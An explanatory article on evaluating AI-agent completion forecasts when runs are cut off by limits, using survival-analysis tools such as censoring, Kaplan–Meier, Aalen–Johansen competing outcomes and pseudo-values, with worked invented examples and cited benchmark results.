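# Checking Predictions That an AI Agent Will Complete a Task When Evaluation Runs Are Cut Off

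## What is being predicted, and what does a cut-off run leave unknown?

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model reads the current state of its task, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again. Evaluators test what agents can do by giving them tasks, and each attempt by one agent at one task is called a run. Long runs take time and money, so evaluators set a limit on hours, steps, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or dollars, and stop the agent when it reaches the limit, whether or not it has finished.

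Anyone about to pay for such a run would want to know its completion probability, the probability that it will end in a correct result. Checking whether these probabilities are accurate requires outcomes, but a limit often stops a run before it has one. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study closes while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event, has methods for handling it.

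Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with the evaluation organisation METR, contains tasks of the relevant size. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the copy must produce the same output as the original on a set of tests, some hidden. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. That is generous for gotree, but a single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, so the seven-day limit would have stopped it well before halfway.

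A forecaster has to know what counts as completing a task before estimating the probability that a run will do it. For example, the best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect but not strictly a solution.

### Calibration when every outcome is known

Suppose a forecaster (a person, a statistical model or the agent itself) gives the gotree run a 0.8 probability of success. The outcome of that one run can't show whether 0.8 was right, because evaluators can observe whether the run succeeded but not its probability of success. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) make the same point about patients in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. Over many runs, though, evaluators can check calibration, which is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of the runs given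 a probability of 0.8 should succeed.

In an invented example with 100 runs, the forecaster predicts completion within 24 hours. The evaluator lets every unfinished run continue for the full 24 hours, so no outcome is missing.

| Predicted probability | Runs | Completed within 24 hours | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |

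Plotting the last column against the first gives a calibration curve. With perfect calibration, every point would lie on the diagonal. This curve starts on the diagonal and then falls below it, so the forecaster's low forecasts are accurate but its higher ones are too high. The points are imprecise, since 18 completions in 30 runs are consistent with any underlying frequency from about 0.42 to 0.75. Real forecasts also take many values, not three, so they would have to be grouped before being plotted this way. Riley and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the individual cases instead, because the choice of groups is arbitrary and a researcher can pick groups that hide the miscalibration.

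If 38 of 100 runs succeed, a forecaster who gives every run a probability of 0.38 is perfectly calibrated overall but no help in choosing between them. Agents have often been poorly calibrated as well. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chances that an agent built on the same model would solve each of 100 software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before any work had begun averaged 99%, but the true success rate was 22%. The calibration curves of all three models lay far below the diagonal, meaning that tasks were solved much less often than predicted. Runs in that experiment took roughly 15 minutes at most, so outcomes were much easier to collect than they would be for runs that take days.

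### Three things a completion probability can mean

A forecast of 0.8 for gotree could be the probability that the agent will deliver a correct program within a stated time, such as 24 hours of work, regardless of the evaluator's limit. It could be the probability that the agent will eventually succeed with unlimited resources. Or it could be the probability that the agent will succeed under the limit actually used. People easily confuse these three targets, and a cut-off run gives different evidence about each.

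If the target is success under the limit actually used, a run that reaches the limit has failed, so its outcome is known. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and counted a run as complete if the agent submitted an answer, right or wrong, before time ran out. By that rule, 62% of runs completed on a task about folding RNA and 95% on a set of astronomy questions. Anyone who had forecast those rates could check the forecast by counting, without survival analysis. But the probability describes the agent and the limit together, so changing the limit changes what is being predicted.

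The same records leave much more unknown about what agents can do with a longer time limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 models on 46 long tasks with a limit of 90 minutes. Of the 660 runs it classed as unresolved, 518 (79%) hit the limit while the agent was still working. "Unresolved" is the correct result for a 90-minute limit, but the outcomes of those 518 runs at three hours are unknown. The benchmark awards partial credit, and the runs stopped by the limit had earned between 0.10 and 0.35 of the available points on average, depending on the model. Most of them evidently had a long way to go, but their scores at 90 minutes don't establish whether the agents would have finished within three hours.

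The gap between the targets varies widely across benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured success at token limits well above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, though there were only 12 problems and results differed greatly between models. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. The agents could submit repeatedly, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right, so the exact figures will not carry over to evaluations that allow one answer. The difference between the benchmarks is still large enough to make it unsafe to assume, as a general rule, that cut-off runs would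 have failed anyway.

In some evaluations the limit matters little because agents stop before reaching it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own earlier code. For six of its models, the median failed step used 24–37% of the time allowed, because the agents judged the work complete and stopped. These steps have known, wrong results, and counting them is a separate problem from handling results that are missing because a run was cut off.

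Success with unlimited resources is the hardest prediction to check. A run that is still going after 19 days might finish on day 20, so no finite wait can show that it would fail. Even a very large limit may not approximate unlimited resources, since McFadyen and colleagues found that all six of their models were still improving on the TerminalBench benchmark at 10 million tokens. If the prediction instead states a horizon, a run that uses it up without completing the task counts as a failure within that horizon.

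"Horizon" has another meaning in this field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a "50%-time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR warns that this is not how long an agent can work by itself. Here, a horizon is the time the agent is allowed. For example, the Gotree task takes 2 to 17 weeks of human time, and Opus 4.7 finished it within a 24-hour horizon.

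### The record of a run

Let T be the time at which a run would complete the task correctly if nobody stopped it. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, set T = ∞ for a run that would never succeed, a convenient convention. Let C be the limit. The evaluator sees neither number for certain, only the smaller of the two and which one it was:

Z = min(T, C)

Δ = 1 if T ≤ C, and Δ = 0 if T > C

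*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes agent runs with the same pair, which is standard in medical statistics. If Δ = 1, the evaluator saw the ending, and if Δ = 0, the evaluator knows only that T is larger than C. Statisticians call a run with Δ = 0 right-censored because T lies to the right of C on the time axis.

The three targets are the probabilities of success within the horizon h, P(T ≤ h); with unlimited resources, P(T < ∞); and under the limit used, P(T ≤ C). Here are four gotree runs with a horizon of 24 hours. The first is as long as the real run, and the others are invented.

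| What happened | Z | Δ | Success within 24 hours? | Success with unlimited resources? | Success under the limit used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at 14 hours, limit 168 | 14 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Completed at 40 hours, limit 168 | 40 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Stopped at its limit of 48 hours | 48 | 0 | no | unknown | no |
| Stopped at its limit of 10 hours | 10 | 0 | unknown | unknown | no |

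The run stopped at 48 hours is censored, but we still know whether it completed the task within 24 hours. A cut-off makes the 24-hour outcome unknown only if it happens before hour 24. In general, the outcome at horizon h is unknown exactly when the run was cut off (Δ = 0) at a time C < h.

A few such gaps can badly distort a calibration curve. In the earlier example, 18 of the 30 runs with a forecast of 0.8 complete within 24 hours, so the observed frequency would be 0.60 if every run were given the full 24 hours. Suppose the evaluator can run only 15 of them, chosen at random, for that long and stops the rest at hour 8. Of the 15 long runs, nine complete and six do not. Of the 15 short runs, five complete before hour 8 and ten are cut off. The evaluator now has 14 completions, six known failures and ten unknown outcomes, so the frequency could be anywhere from 14/30 to 24/30, or 0.47 to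 0.80. The forecaster would be perfectly calibrated on these runs at the top of that range and badly overconfident at the bottom. Dropping the ten unknown outcomes gives 14/20, or 0.70, which is too high because a short run is then counted only if it completed before hour 8. Counting them as failures gives 0.47, which is too low.

The words "survive" and "truncated" can cause confusion here. Engineers use these methods to study "time to failure", where the event is a machine breaking down and a late event is good news. Here the event is usually completion, so a run that "survives" has not finished yet, and a long survival is bad news. Evaluators often call a cut-off run truncated, but truncation has a different meaning in statistics. *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* explains that under truncation, subjects whose time falls outside a certain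 interval cannot be observed at all. Its example is a hospital database that patients enter only after a certain test, so anyone who died before the test does not appear in it. An agent log would be truncated if the software saved only completed runs. A cut-off run that stays in the log with its stopping time is censored, and the stopping time is still useful information.

### Which clock

T and C can be measured in units other than hours. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists loop iterations, tool calls, tokens and wall-clock time among the components of a run's length, and describes one run that took 98 actions but only 22 minutes. Wiedmann and colleagues chose wall-clock time because a single step in their tasks could be anything from reading a file to training a model, and because a token limit would not restrict code execution, which took up most of the time. Lotan and colleagues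 count interactions. Money is another option, and a dollar limit would cut off different runs than a token limit because models differ in cost per token. In Li and colleagues' figures, Hy3 used about 25 million tokens per task at a cost of $3.62, while GPT-5.4 used about 11 million at a cost of $25.77.

The horizon and the limit should be measured in the same unit wherever possible. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour, and the 19-day run less than $6 an hour. At a constant rate of spending, a $100 limit would have stopped the first after about five and a half hours and the second after more than 17. A fixed dollar limit therefore gives some runs more hours than others, and the difference may be related to how the run is going, because an agent that uses tokens quickly without making progress reaches the limit in fewer hours.

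### Independent censoring

Filling the blanks takes an assumption about the runs behind them. The usual one is independent censoring: being cut off says nothing about how the run would have gone on. Among runs of the same kind that are still unfinished at a given moment, those that the evaluator stops would have completed later at the same rate as those that the evaluator leaves running. In symbols,

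T ⊥ C | X

which reads "T is independent of C, given X". X stands for what the evaluator knew at the start, such as the task and the model.

In the example of 30 runs, the assumption lets the evaluator estimate how many of the cut-off runs would have finished. Suppose five of the nine completions among the long runs came in the first eight hours, the same number as in the short group. That leaves ten long runs unfinished at hour 8, of which four finished by hour 24. Because the evaluator assigned the time limits at random, the ten cut-off runs should have done about as well. Crediting them with four completions gives 18 out of 30, or 0.60, which is the right answer, though real data would not match so neatly. If the evaluator had instead stopped the ten runs because they looked stuck, four would be too many.

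The condition "given X" matters when time limits depend on the kind of task. If an evaluator allows two hours for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones, T and C are linked across the whole pool, because tasks with short limits also tend to be completed quickly. The link disappears within each kind of task, so it doesn't bias an analysis that takes the kind of task into account.

Full independence is slightly more than the standard methods need. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* uses a weaker condition from the statisticians Fleming and Harrington, which concerns the hazard h(t), the rate at which runs still unfinished at time t complete just then. The hazard among all such runs has to equal the hazard among those that nobody has yet cut off:

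h(t | X) = h(t | C > t, X)

Evaluators cannot tell from Z and Δ alone whether either condition holds, because the evidence would be in the part of each cut-off run that never happened. They have to argue from how they set the limits. Lotan and colleagues guarantee independence by drawing each limit at random, with probabilities that depend only on information they already have. Raghu and colleagues accept step and compute budgets fixed in advance, but rule out a monitor that stops a run because it looks likely to fail.

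## How should correct, wrong and unfinished runs be counted?

A run can end in a correct result, end in a wrong one, or still be going when the evaluator stops it. To check a completion probability, the evaluator must estimate how often runs reach a correct result by the horizon, and this estimate depends on how the evaluator counts the wrong and unfinished runs.

### What evaluators do now

In the main experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, 19.3% of 8,640 runs ran out of time before the agent submitted an answer. The agents had to find and operate a published scientific model, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. Unfinished runs received no score, so the average scores cover only finished runs, and Wiedmann and colleagues report the completion rate separately. They also recorded whether each finished run scored clearly above a trivial answer. Multiplying the completion rate by the share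 of finished runs that did so gives the share of all runs that finished and clearly beat a trivial answer. The remaining runs either finished without clearly beating it or did not finish.

| Task | Finished, above the bar | Finished, below the bar | Ran out of time | Above the bar, among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | 56.3% | 5.4% | 38.3% | 91.3% |
| Galaxy redshifts | 35.3% | 41.0% | 23.7% | 46.2% |
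| DNA promoters | 88.9% | 0.4% | 10.7% | 99.5% |
| Astronomy questions | 90.8% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

Agents that finished the RNA task nearly always met the success threshold, and most unsuccessful attempts ran out of time. On the galaxy task, most unsuccessful runs finished with a poor answer. A longer time limit might have changed the outcome of many RNA runs, but it could not have changed the result for the 41% of galaxy runs that finished below the threshold.

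Whether a run finishes is also partly luck. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration (a combination of model, instructions, time limit and other settings) five times, and 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not others.

Averaging only finished runs can make extra time look harmful. For the smallest of the three models, raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the average score by 0.067, on a scale where 0 is the language model's score alone and 1 is the specialist model's score. Weaker runs that the short limit would have excluded may have finished under the longer one and lowered the average. When Wiedmann and colleagues compared only configurations with at least one finished run under every limit, the drop shrank to 0.045. When they required at least three, it disappeared, with averages of 0.81 under the short limit and 0.82 under the long one. They conclude that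 part of the original drop came from the selection of runs.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. METR runs each task six times, up to a token and time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had a sufficient token budget. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes the scoring as pass or fail. A run that hits the limit therefore presumably counts as a fail, although METR does not say this in its account of the procedure. That would suit a forecast of success within the limit used, but not a forecast of success with more time.

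Generous run limits become harder to provide as tasks get longer. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Eight runs and two shortcuts

In this invented example, an evaluator wants to know how often an agent completes a task correctly within a horizon of 10 hours, and has eight runs with different limits.

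| Run | Limit (hours) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Correct at 1 hour |
| 2 | 2 | Cut off at 2 hours |
| 3 | 12 | Correct at 3 hours |
| 4 | 12 | Wrong at 4 hours |
| 5 | 5 | Cut off at 5 hours |
| 6 | 12 | Correct at 6 hours |
| 7 | 12 | Still going at 10 hours |
| 8 | 12 | Still going at 10 hours |

Runs 7 and 8 used up the horizon without succeeding and run 4 gave a wrong answer, so all three count as failures. Only runs 2 and 5 have unknown outcomes. Without an assumption about those two runs, the evaluator can say only that the success rate lies between 3/8, if both would have failed, and 5/8, if both would have succeeded.

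One shortcut is to count both cut-off runs as failures, which gives 3/8, or 0.375. This is the bottom of the range.

Another shortcut is to drop them, which leaves six runs, three of which succeeded, and gives 0.500. An evaluator who also dropped runs 7 and 8, because they never finished either, would get 3/4. That figure is the accuracy of the answers that agents submitted, not the probability of success within 10 hours.

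Both shortcuts discard information. Run 5 went five hours without finishing, so it was not a quick success. The evaluator should be able to use that fact without assuming how the run would have ended.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The Kaplan–Meier estimator does this by breaking the 10 hours into steps. It estimates the share of runs still unfinished at each time, and it uses a cut-off run up to the moment when the evaluator stopped it. Suppose for now that completion is the only way a run can end. At each time tⱼ when a run completes, let nⱼ be the number of runs under observation just before, and dⱼ the number that complete at that moment. The fraction that get past tⱼ without completing is 1 − dⱼ/nⱼ. Multiplying these fractions gives the share still unfinished at time t:

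S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all completion times tⱼ ≤ t

Run 1 completes at hour 1, when all eight runs are under observation, so the estimated unfinished share is 7/8. The evaluator stops run 2 at hour 2, which doesn't change the estimate but leaves only six runs under observation. When run 3 completes at hour 3, the estimate falls to 7/8 × 5/6, or 0.729.

Run 4 now causes a problem, because it submitted a wrong answer at hour 4 and the method has room for only two kinds of record, completed and cut off. Since run 4 did not complete the task correctly, the evaluator might label it as cut off at hour 4. The evaluator then stops run 5 at hour 5, and three runs remain when run 6 completes at hour 6. The unfinished share becomes

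7/8 × 5/6 × 2/3 = 0.486

and the estimated probability of success by 10 hours is 1 − 0.486, or 0.514.

Labelling run 4 as cut off gives it some credit for a correct answer that it might have given later, because the calculation assumes that a cut-off run would have gone on like the runs still under observation. But run 4 had already submitted its answer and ended, so extra time would not have made it succeed.

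### Wrong answers as a competing outcome

Statisticians call an ending like run 4's a competing outcome because it makes correct completion impossible. In a study of deaths from cancer, for example, death from another cause is a competing outcome.

The rules of the evaluation determine which events are competing outcomes. If an agent can submit repeatedly, as in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a wrong submission isn't a competing outcome, because the agent may still succeed later. An agent that gives up or wrongly declares the work complete ends the run, so those events do compete with success. METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure fails. A failure unrelated to the agent's work is better treated as a cut-off than as a wrong answer. If the agent caused the failure, for instance by deleting files it needed, the evaluator has good reason to count it as a competing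 outcome.

Each run's record therefore needs a third code, Δ = 2, which means the run ended with a wrong result at time Z.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator extends Kaplan–Meier to this kind of record. At each correct ending, it multiplies two numbers. One is the estimated share of runs that have not yet ended in any way, and the other is the fraction of those under observation that end correctly at that moment. Adding up the products gives the probability of a correct ending by time t:

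F₁(t) = sum of S(tⱼ just before) × d₁ⱼ/nⱼ over all times tⱼ ≤ t

Here d₁ⱼ is the number of correct endings at tⱼ, and S now falls at every ending, correct or wrong. The same formula with wrong endings gives F₂(t), the probability of a wrong ending.

| Hour | Event | Runs under observation | Share not yet ended, before | Added to "correct" | Added to "wrong" | Share not yet ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
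| 1 | Run 1 correct | 8 | 1.000 | 0.125 | – | 0.875 |
| 2 | Run 2 cut off | 7 | 0.875 | – | – | 0.875 |
| 3 | Run 3 correct | 6 | 0.875 | 0.146 | – | 0.729 |
| 4 | Run 4 wrong | 5 | 0.729 | – | 0.146 | 0.583 |
| 5 | Run 5 cut off | 4 | 0.583 | – | – | 0.583 |
| 6 | Run 6 correct | 3 | 0.583 | 0.194 | – | 0.389 |

The "correct" column adds up to 0.465, which is the Aalen–Johansen estimate of success by 10 hours. The estimated probability of a wrong answer by then is 0.146, and the probability that a run is still going at 10 hours is 0.389, so the three add up to 1.

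Redistributing the shares of stopped runs also gives 0.465. Each run starts with an equal share of 1/8. When the evaluator stops a run, the runs still going split its share equally. Run 2's share goes to runs 3 to 8, which then have 0.146 each. Run 4 keeps its 0.146 because it ended on its own. Run 5's share goes to runs 6, 7 and 8, which then have 0.194 each. The three successful runs hold 0.125, 0.146 and 0.194, or 0.465 in total.

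If the evaluator labels run 4 as cut off, its share also passes to later runs, and a third of it eventually reaches run 6. That third is 0.049, the difference between 0.514 and 0.465. The error also shows up if the evaluator uses the same method to estimate the probability of a wrong answer, this time labelling correct runs as cut off. The probabilities of the three possible outcomes then add up to 1.10, with 0.514 for success, 0.200 for a wrong answer and 0.389 for runs still going.

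The Aalen–Johansen estimator still requires censoring to be independent of correct endings, and now of wrong endings as well. It also requires some runs that last until the horizon. If every limit had been five hours or less, the eight runs would have given no evidence about the second half of the period.

### Which way each shortcut errs

The eight runs illustrate the arithmetic, but they can't show that any method is biased. Bias is the difference between a method's average estimate over many samples and the true value, and nobody knows the true success rate of this invented agent. The estimates also depend heavily on single runs. If run 6 had given a wrong answer instead of a correct one, the Aalen–Johansen estimate would have been 0.271, a change larger than the gap between any two of the four estimates.

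A larger invented example with a known answer does show the bias. Suppose that, given 10 hours, 30% of runs end correctly at hour 3, 20% end wrongly at hour 4, 20% end correctly at hour 8 and 30% are still going at hour 10. The true probability of success by 10 hours is 0.50. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, limiting a random half to 5 hours and the rest to 12. To remove chance variation, assume both halves match the percentages exactly. The 5-hour runs produce 150 correct answers, 100 wrong ones and 250 cut-offs. The 12-hour runs produce 250 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, with 150 runs still going at hour 10.

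| Method | Calculation | Estimated success by 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count cut-off runs as failures | 400/1,000 | 0.40 |
| Drop cut-off runs | 400/750 | 0.53 |
| Kaplan–Meier, wrong answers labelled as cut off | 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Aalen–Johansen | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who gave each of these runs a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated overall. The same forecaster would look overconfident by 10 percentage points if judged by the first row of the table, and underconfident by 8 points if judged by the third.

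Counting cut-off runs as failures can only make the estimate too low, whatever the reason the runs were stopped. If T is the time of correct completion and C is the limit, this method measures P(T ≤ h and T ≤ C) instead of P(T ≤ h). It leaves out the runs that would have succeeded after their limit but by the horizon h, which are a share P(C < T ≤ h) of all runs. The bias is zero only if none of the cut-off runs would have succeeded by the horizon, which may be nearly true for an agent that is very bad at the task.

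Labelling wrong answers as cut off can raise the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the success rate but never lower it. The method then estimates how often agents would succeed if wrong answers were impossible and runs kept reaching correct answers at the same rate. The overestimate grows with the number of wrong answers. If agents gave right and wrong answers at equal, constant rates and nobody stopped a run, half of the runs would eventually succeed, but this estimate would climb towards 1.

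Dropping cut-off runs biases the estimate in a less predictable direction. A run that ends at hour 3 stays in the data if its limit was at least three hours, while a run that is still going at the horizon stays only if its limit was at least 10. The remaining data therefore contain too many quick endings. If every ending is correct, the estimate is too high, as in the earlier example where dropping ten runs gave 0.70 instead of 0.60. Quick wrong answers can make it too low. Suppose 500 runs end wrongly at hour 1 and another 500 would end correctly at hour 9, with the same random limits of 5 and 12 hours. All the wrong runs stay in the data but only 250 of the correct ones do, so the estimate is 0.33 when the truth is 0.50. Keeping only the runs with long limits, including those that ended early, would avoid this problem but discard more data.

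METR estimates how long a task takes by averaging successful human attempts and leaving out failed ones, because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant. It acknowledges that its estimates would be longer if it treated a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28–47% but changes the rate at which they double by less than 10%. Leaving out unfinished attempts can therefore affect an estimated level much more than its trend. However, independent censoring is more doubtful here than for an agent stopped at a fixed limit, because people who give up may differ from those who persist.

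To check calibration, the evaluator can group runs by predicted probability and calculate an Aalen–Johansen estimate within each group. This works when the groups are large. Fitting a smooth calibration curve requires a separate outcome for every run, which pseudo-values can supply.

### Predicting all three outcomes for language models

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply the idea of competing outcomes to language models that answer questions under a token limit, using a method called CRATER. Their data are single responses to mathematics questions, written without tools, rather than agent runs. The questions come from MATH, a collection of school mathematics competition problems. Ten model configurations answered each of 2,787 questions ten times, for a total of 278,700 responses. The limit was 4,096 tokens, and 3.42% of responses reached it.

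One question asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. The model Qwen3-8B found it after 1,478 tokens in one response. In another, it made an arithmetic error while checking 97, moved on and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third response was still testing 43 when it ran out of tokens.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives one set of probabilities for a whole group of runs, whereas CRATER, a regression model, gives separate probabilities for each question before the language model starts to answer. CRATER calculates these probabilities from two hazards. The hazard λ₁(t) is the rate at which responses still unfinished after t tokens end correctly at that point, and λ₂(t) is the corresponding rate for wrong endings. Both depend on the model configuration, the number of tokens written so far and ten numbers that summarise the question. Jiang and colleagues calculate those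 ten numbers from the question's text, using a procedure trained to separate the subjects and difficulty levels in MATH.

To fit the hazards, Jiang and colleagues look for the values that make the observed responses most probable, with a penalty that discourages abrupt changes in how the rates vary over time. A response that ended or reached the limit after t tokens contributes this factor to the likelihood:

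λ₁(t) if correct, λ₂(t) if wrong, or 1 if cut off, multiplied by exp(−∫₀ᵗ [λ₁(u) + λ₂(u)] du)

The exponential is the probability of getting through t tokens without either kind of ending. Every response contributes this probability, because every response got that far. A finished response also contributes the rate of the ending it reached. A cut-off response contributes only the exponential, so it counts as evidence that the answer takes longer than 4,096 tokens, but not as evidence about whether the answer would have been right.

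If both rates are constant, the most probable value of each is the number of endings of that type divided by the total time under observation. Up to hour 10, the eight agent runs lasted 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 10 + 10 = 41 hours, with three correct endings and one wrong one, so the rates are 3/41 and 1/41 per hour. Three-quarters of endings are correct, and the probability of ending within 10 hours is 1 − exp(−10 × 4/41), or 0.623. The probability of a correct ending within 10 hours is therefore 0.75 × 0.623, or 0.467. This is close to the Aalen–Johansen estimate of 0.465, although with so few runs the close agreement is partly luck.

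In all ten configurations, the fitted rate of correct endings rose early and then declined, so a response that had passed the peak without finishing was less likely to reach a correct answer in its next few tokens. CRATER allows for this by letting the rates change as the response gets longer.

Jiang and colleagues fitted the model on 1,400 questions and tested it on the other 1,387. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. They averaged this score over all token limits up to 4,096. CRATER scored 0.0910 on the test questions, compared with 0.0996 for a version that ignored both the question and the number of tokens written. Information about the question accounted for more of the improvement than information about timing. CRATER scored 0.0738 on the questions used for fitting,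 so its predictions were noticeably worse for new questions.

At the full limit, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was close to the observed frequency for all ten configurations. CRATER was less accurate on the other two outcomes, predicting too few wrong answers and too many unfinished runs. The averages also hid differences between easy and hard questions. In the two configurations that Jiang and colleagues broke down by difficulty, correct answers to the easiest questions initially arrived sooner than predicted, and those to the hardest questions later.

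Errors were larger for predictions about repeated attempts. If each response has probability p of being correct, and the responses are independent, the probability that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. With CRATER's values of p and a limit of 512 tokens, this formula gives an average of 0.90, but the observed figure was 0.51. Part of the reason is that some questions are much easier or harder for the model than p indicates. Ten attempts at a question the model almost never solves will probably all fail, but if p is moderate, the formula predicts that at least one will probably succeed. After Jiang and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities and allowed for the remaining variation between questions, the prediction fell to 0.52.

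None of this tests how well the method recovers missing outcomes. Every response had the same limit of 4,096 tokens, and no prediction went past that limit, so the outcome at every horizon was known. With no cut-offs before the horizon, the Aalen–Johansen estimate is just the observed proportion. Agent evaluations with limits of 2, 5 and 12 hours are harder, and only a test with limits that vary in this way would show how well CRATER handles them.

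The counts of the three outcomes are informative even without the model. On the test questions, Gemma4-31B gave 13,496 correct answers and 330 wrong ones, and reached the limit 44 times. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave 12,711 correct answers and 211 wrong ones, and reached the limit 948 times. Qwen has the higher accuracy if unfinished responses are dropped (98.4% against 97.6%), but Gemma has the higher share of correct answers among all responses (97.3% against 91.6%) because it finished more often. Jiang and colleagues express the probability of success within a limit as the probability of finishing multiplied by the accuracy of the finished answers.

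To save money, Jiang and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a model and a token limit for each question in advance. Sending every question to Gemma4-31B, the most successful configuration, with the full limit gave 97.30% correct answers. Choosing with CRATER instead gave 96.42% and lowered the mean cost by 53.39%.

That saving came from a version of CRATER that describes each question with many more numbers. The main version, which uses ten numbers, saved 45.19%. A simpler method that looks up similar questions saved 43.95% using the longer description, also with about 96.4% correct. Even assigning questions at random among a few configurations, in fixed proportions, saved 20.38% with 96.42% correct. Much of the saving therefore did not require a model of when responses end.

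The prices were also hypothetical. Jiang and colleagues based them on model size and accuracy, which made Gemma4-31B about 11 times as expensive per token as Qwen3.6-A3B, which answered 94% of the training questions correctly. When they removed the price differences due to size, the saving fell to between 5.55% and 11.73%, and accuracy fell by more than the one percentage point they had set as acceptable. Most of the choices also kept the full 4,096-token limit, so the result does not isolate the benefit of choosing a limit for each question.

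## How do pseudo-values give an unfinished run a usable outcome?

A smooth calibration curve needs an outcome for every run, including the cut-off ones. A pseudo-value is a stand-in for that outcome. The evaluator calculates one for every run, finished or not, from how much the group's estimate changes when that run is left out.

### The formula

Let θ̂ be the estimated probability of success by the horizon, based on all n runs. Let θ̂₋ᵢ be the same estimate after the evaluator removes run i and repeats the calculation with the other n − 1. Overgaard, Andersen and Parner (2023), in *Pseudo-observations in a multistate setting*, define the pseudo-value of run i as

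θ̂ᵢ = n × θ̂ − (n − 1) × θ̂₋ᵢ

Statisticians call this way of leaving out one observation at a time the jackknife.

The formula is easiest to understand when no outcomes are missing. Write yⱼ = 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate is then a plain mean, and Therneau (2026), in *Pseudo-values for survival data*, shows that the formula returns the run's own outcome:

n × (sum of all yⱼ)/n − (n − 1) × (sum of all yⱼ except yᵢ)/(n − 1) = yᵢ

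For example, if three of eight runs succeed, n × θ̂ is 3. Removing a successful run leaves two successes, so its pseudo-value is 3 − 2 = 1. Removing a failed run leaves three, so its pseudo-value is 3 − 3 = 0.

When some runs are cut off, n × θ̂ is an estimate of the number of successes instead of a count. A run's pseudo-value is still the difference that run makes to the total.

### Pseudo-values for the eight runs

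In the eight-run example, the Aalen–Johansen estimate of success within 10 hours was 0.465. Multiplying the unrounded figure by eight gives an estimated 3.722 successes.

To find the pseudo-value of run 2, which the evaluator stopped at hour 2, repeat the estimate with the other seven runs:

- Run 1 succeeds at hour 1, when seven runs are under observation. It adds 1/7, or 0.143, and 6/7 of runs have not ended.
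- Run 3 succeeds at hour 3, with six under observation. It adds 6/7 × 1/6, or 0.143, and 5/7 have not ended.
- Run 4 gives a wrong answer at hour 4, with five under observation. It adds nothing to the successes, and 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/7 have not ended.
- The evaluator stops run 5 at hour 5, so only three runs are under observation when run 6 succeeds at hour 6. It adds 4/7 × 1/3, or 0.190.

The total is 0.476, and the pseudo-value of run 2 is 3.722 − 7 × 0.476 = 0.389.

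If we put run 2 back and remove run 6, run 1 again adds 1/7, or 0.143. The evaluator stops run 2 at hour 2, which leaves five runs under observation at hour 3, so run 3 adds 6/7 × 1/5, or 0.171. No other run succeeds, so the estimate is 0.314, and the pseudo-value of run 6 is 3.722 − 7 × 0.314 = 1.522.

| Run | What happened | Estimate without this run | Pseudo-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct at 1 hour | 0.389 | 1.000 |
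| 2 | Cut off at 2 hours | 0.476 | 0.389 |
| 3 | Correct at 3 hours | 0.371 | 1.122 |
| 4 | Wrong at 4 hours | 0.543 | −0.078 |
| 5 | Cut off at 5 hours | 0.486 | 0.322 |
| 6 | Correct at 6 hours | 0.314 | 1.522 |
| 7 | Still going at 10 hours | 0.571 | −0.278 |
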